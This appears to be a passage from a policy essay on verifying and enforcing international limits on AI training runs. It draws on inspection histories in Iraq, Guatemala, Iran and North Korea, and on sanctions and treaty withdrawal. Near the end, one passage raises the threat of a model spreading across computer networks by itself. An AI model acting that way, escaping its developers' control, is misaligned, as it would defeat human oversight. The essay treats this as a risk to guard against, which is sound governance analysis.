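A host country that expects a bad report may try to stop the experts' work. Iraq stopped inspections of new sites in August 1998 and ended its cooperation with UNSCOM's monitoring in October. It agreed to resume cooperation in November under the threat of air strikes, but the inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the bombing began.

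The inspectors still had their files. In January 1999 UNSCOM listed the weapons and materials that Iraq had not accounted for, and its successor later studied commercial satellite images. IAEA inspectors could also count the remaining declared uranium at Tuwaitha once a year from 2000 to 2002, because Iraq's older safeguards agreement still gave them that right. These sources could not show whether Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged, wrongly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

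Guatemala declined to renew a different kind of mission, the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG). Under an agreement with the UN, the commission's foreign investigators had worked with Guatemalan prosecutors since 2007. They gathered evidence and could join prosecutions, but Guatemalan judges decided the cases. In 2015 an inquiry into customs fraud led President Otto Pérez Molina to resign. Two years later the commission and the attorney general sought to remove the immunity of his successor, Jimmy Morales, over campaign money. Morales tried to expel the head of the commission, later barred him from the country, and refused to renew the commission's mandate. In January 2019 the Constitutional Court blocked an attempt to end the agreement early, but the mandate expired that September.

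After that, the commission could not investigate anything new in Guatemala. It had published its findings and passed its cases to local prosecutors, and in December 2022 a Guatemalan court convicted Pérez Molina of customs fraud. The conviction is good evidence that work shared with a host's own institutions can outlast the mission. But by then the attorney general had dismissed the chief prosecutor of the unit that took over many of the cases, and the prosecutor had fled the country. An AI mission that leaves all its evidence with a national regulator would similarly depend on the regulator's independence.

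Iran still has legal obligations to the IAEA, but the agency has lost most of its access. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published what it presents as the text of the agency's November report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). According to this text, the agency stopped verification when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A new agreement on inspection procedures, signed in Cairo in September, lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it void.

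Fighting resumed in February 2026, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, and as of November the Bushehr power station was the only site inspectors had recently visited. Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran has not supplied a written account of its uranium. The danger to inspectors at a bombed site and the worry that their information could help an attacker are both real, but they don't explain this omission. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West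 presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

The agency can still estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* notes that the agency has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan and does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency's overall finding in November was that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This finding reflects missing evidence, and governments would be wrong to treat it as proof of diversion.

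An AI mission's knowledge would go out of date much faster. The 30,000 chips in the earlier examples can perform about 10²⁴ operations a day, so the host could complete a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling in a single day without monitoring. After 96 days, the mission could no longer rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations. It should therefore store hashes of the host's records abroad and update them daily. If the inspectors later returned, they could at least check whether anyone had altered the records from before the break.

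### Responses to a violation

The quickest response is one the parties have already written into the agreement. The agreement could require a developer to pause every large run at 80 per cent of the limit until the mission confirms the total. If the mission or the board took too long, the host would bear the delay, though it could use the chips for other permitted work in the meantime. The host would also want a deadline for the mission, since a rival could otherwise hold up a lawful project by asking endless questions.

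If a run continues after the alarm, the time left before it reaches the limit depends on the size of the cluster. On 30,000 chips, a run that has reached 80 per cent of 10²⁶ operations needs another 19 days to reach the limit. On 100,000 chips, it needs less than six. A board that meets two weeks after the alarm would be in time to stop the first run but not the second. The head of the mission should therefore be able to order a short pause, which would lapse unless the board confirmed it. The host would have to accept this limited supervisory power in advance.

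Governments can be slow to act when nothing compels them to hurry. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and reported it to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days later. In that time, 30,000 chips could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ operations and most of a fifth.

Once training is over, a host can copy a two-terabyte model to another site in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. An order to destroy the model would be almost impossible to verify, because the experts could watch the host erase one copy without knowing how many others existed. Other governments would do better to restrict the chips and electricity the host needs to run the model for many users, although a few dozen chips would still be enough for some dangerous uses.

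Suppliers can withhold chips and donors can withhold funds without waiting for an international vote. They can also resume deliveries once the host corrects the fault, which gives the host a reason to correct it. As in the Gulf, though, this leverage depends on the host needing the next delivery.

Sanctions reach further but usually take longer. The IAEA's board reported Iran in February 2006, the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium in July, and the first sanctions followed in December. Iran then increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000 before accepting limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. The sanctions probably helped bring Iran to that deal, but they did not stop the work during the negotiations. In 2026 even a Security Council order looks unlikely, since Russia and China can veto it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the latest referral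 "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even a good voting rule cannot make a powerful state apply a penalty. An AI agreement could use the same principle for chip deliveries, which would stop after a finding of violation unless the parties voted to continue them.

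The other party can also stop observing its own limits. Treaty law generally allows this after a serious breach of a two-party agreement, and the party can act without a board, a supplier or a majority vote. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. The withdrawal did not get Russia to give up the missile, and it ended whatever restraint the treaty still placed on either country.

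Release from an AI limit helps the honest party only if it can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A party that discovered a year of cheating might therefore already have lost a six-month lead. It would also have to train new models in a hurry, which is when developers are most likely to neglect safety. A more limited release might do less harm. The honest party could have the right to one training run of the same size as the forbidden one, observed by the mission, while the other limits remained in force.

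### Is verification useless without enforcement?

The argument is that if nobody can punish violations, a state that cheats loses little by being caught, while honest states make concessions and get nothing in return. Iran's case seems to support this, because the IAEA did not regain access to the bombed sites in more than a year of findings and resolutions.

But the argument covers only hosts that cheat. When a host keeps its promise, a credible report reassures the host's rivals, and nobody has to enforce anything. South Africa's neighbours did not need sanctions once the IAEA had accounted for its enriched uranium. If two states are racing because each suspects the other, this reassurance may be the most valuable thing a mission can provide.

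Discovering a violation can be useful even when nobody can punish it. The Security Council imposed no sanctions when North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. But the IAEA's findings alerted the United States, which negotiated an agreement in 1994 that froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. The warning delayed North Korea's weapons programme, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

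Whether a warning is enough in the case of AI depends on the danger and on how much time the warning leaves. Suppose a mission reads its instruments once a month and needs two weeks to analyse the readings. It would detect a 96-day run by about the 44th day, leaving other governments about 52 days. They could use the time to repair weaknesses in hospital and power-grid software, protect their own models from theft, or prepare to match the host's run. If the host used 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days and could be over before the mission noticed it. Other states therefore benefit more from frequent readings than from a very precise estimate that arrives late.

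Early warning protects states well against a rival gaining an advantage, partly against somebody misusing a model, and poorly against developers losing control of one. If a model could spread across computer networks by itself, foreign governments would need someone with the power to stop the run, and a warning would help them much less. A state that takes this danger seriously should insist on the automatic pause, or something equally quick, before it accepts limits of its own.

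Warnings can also provoke responses that no agreement provides for. Israel attacked Iran the day after the board's finding of June 2025, although the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Israel had considered such an attack for years, so the finding was hardly the only cause. But the attacks ended inspections at the most important sites, and 17 months later the agency still could not verify what had happened to the uranium.
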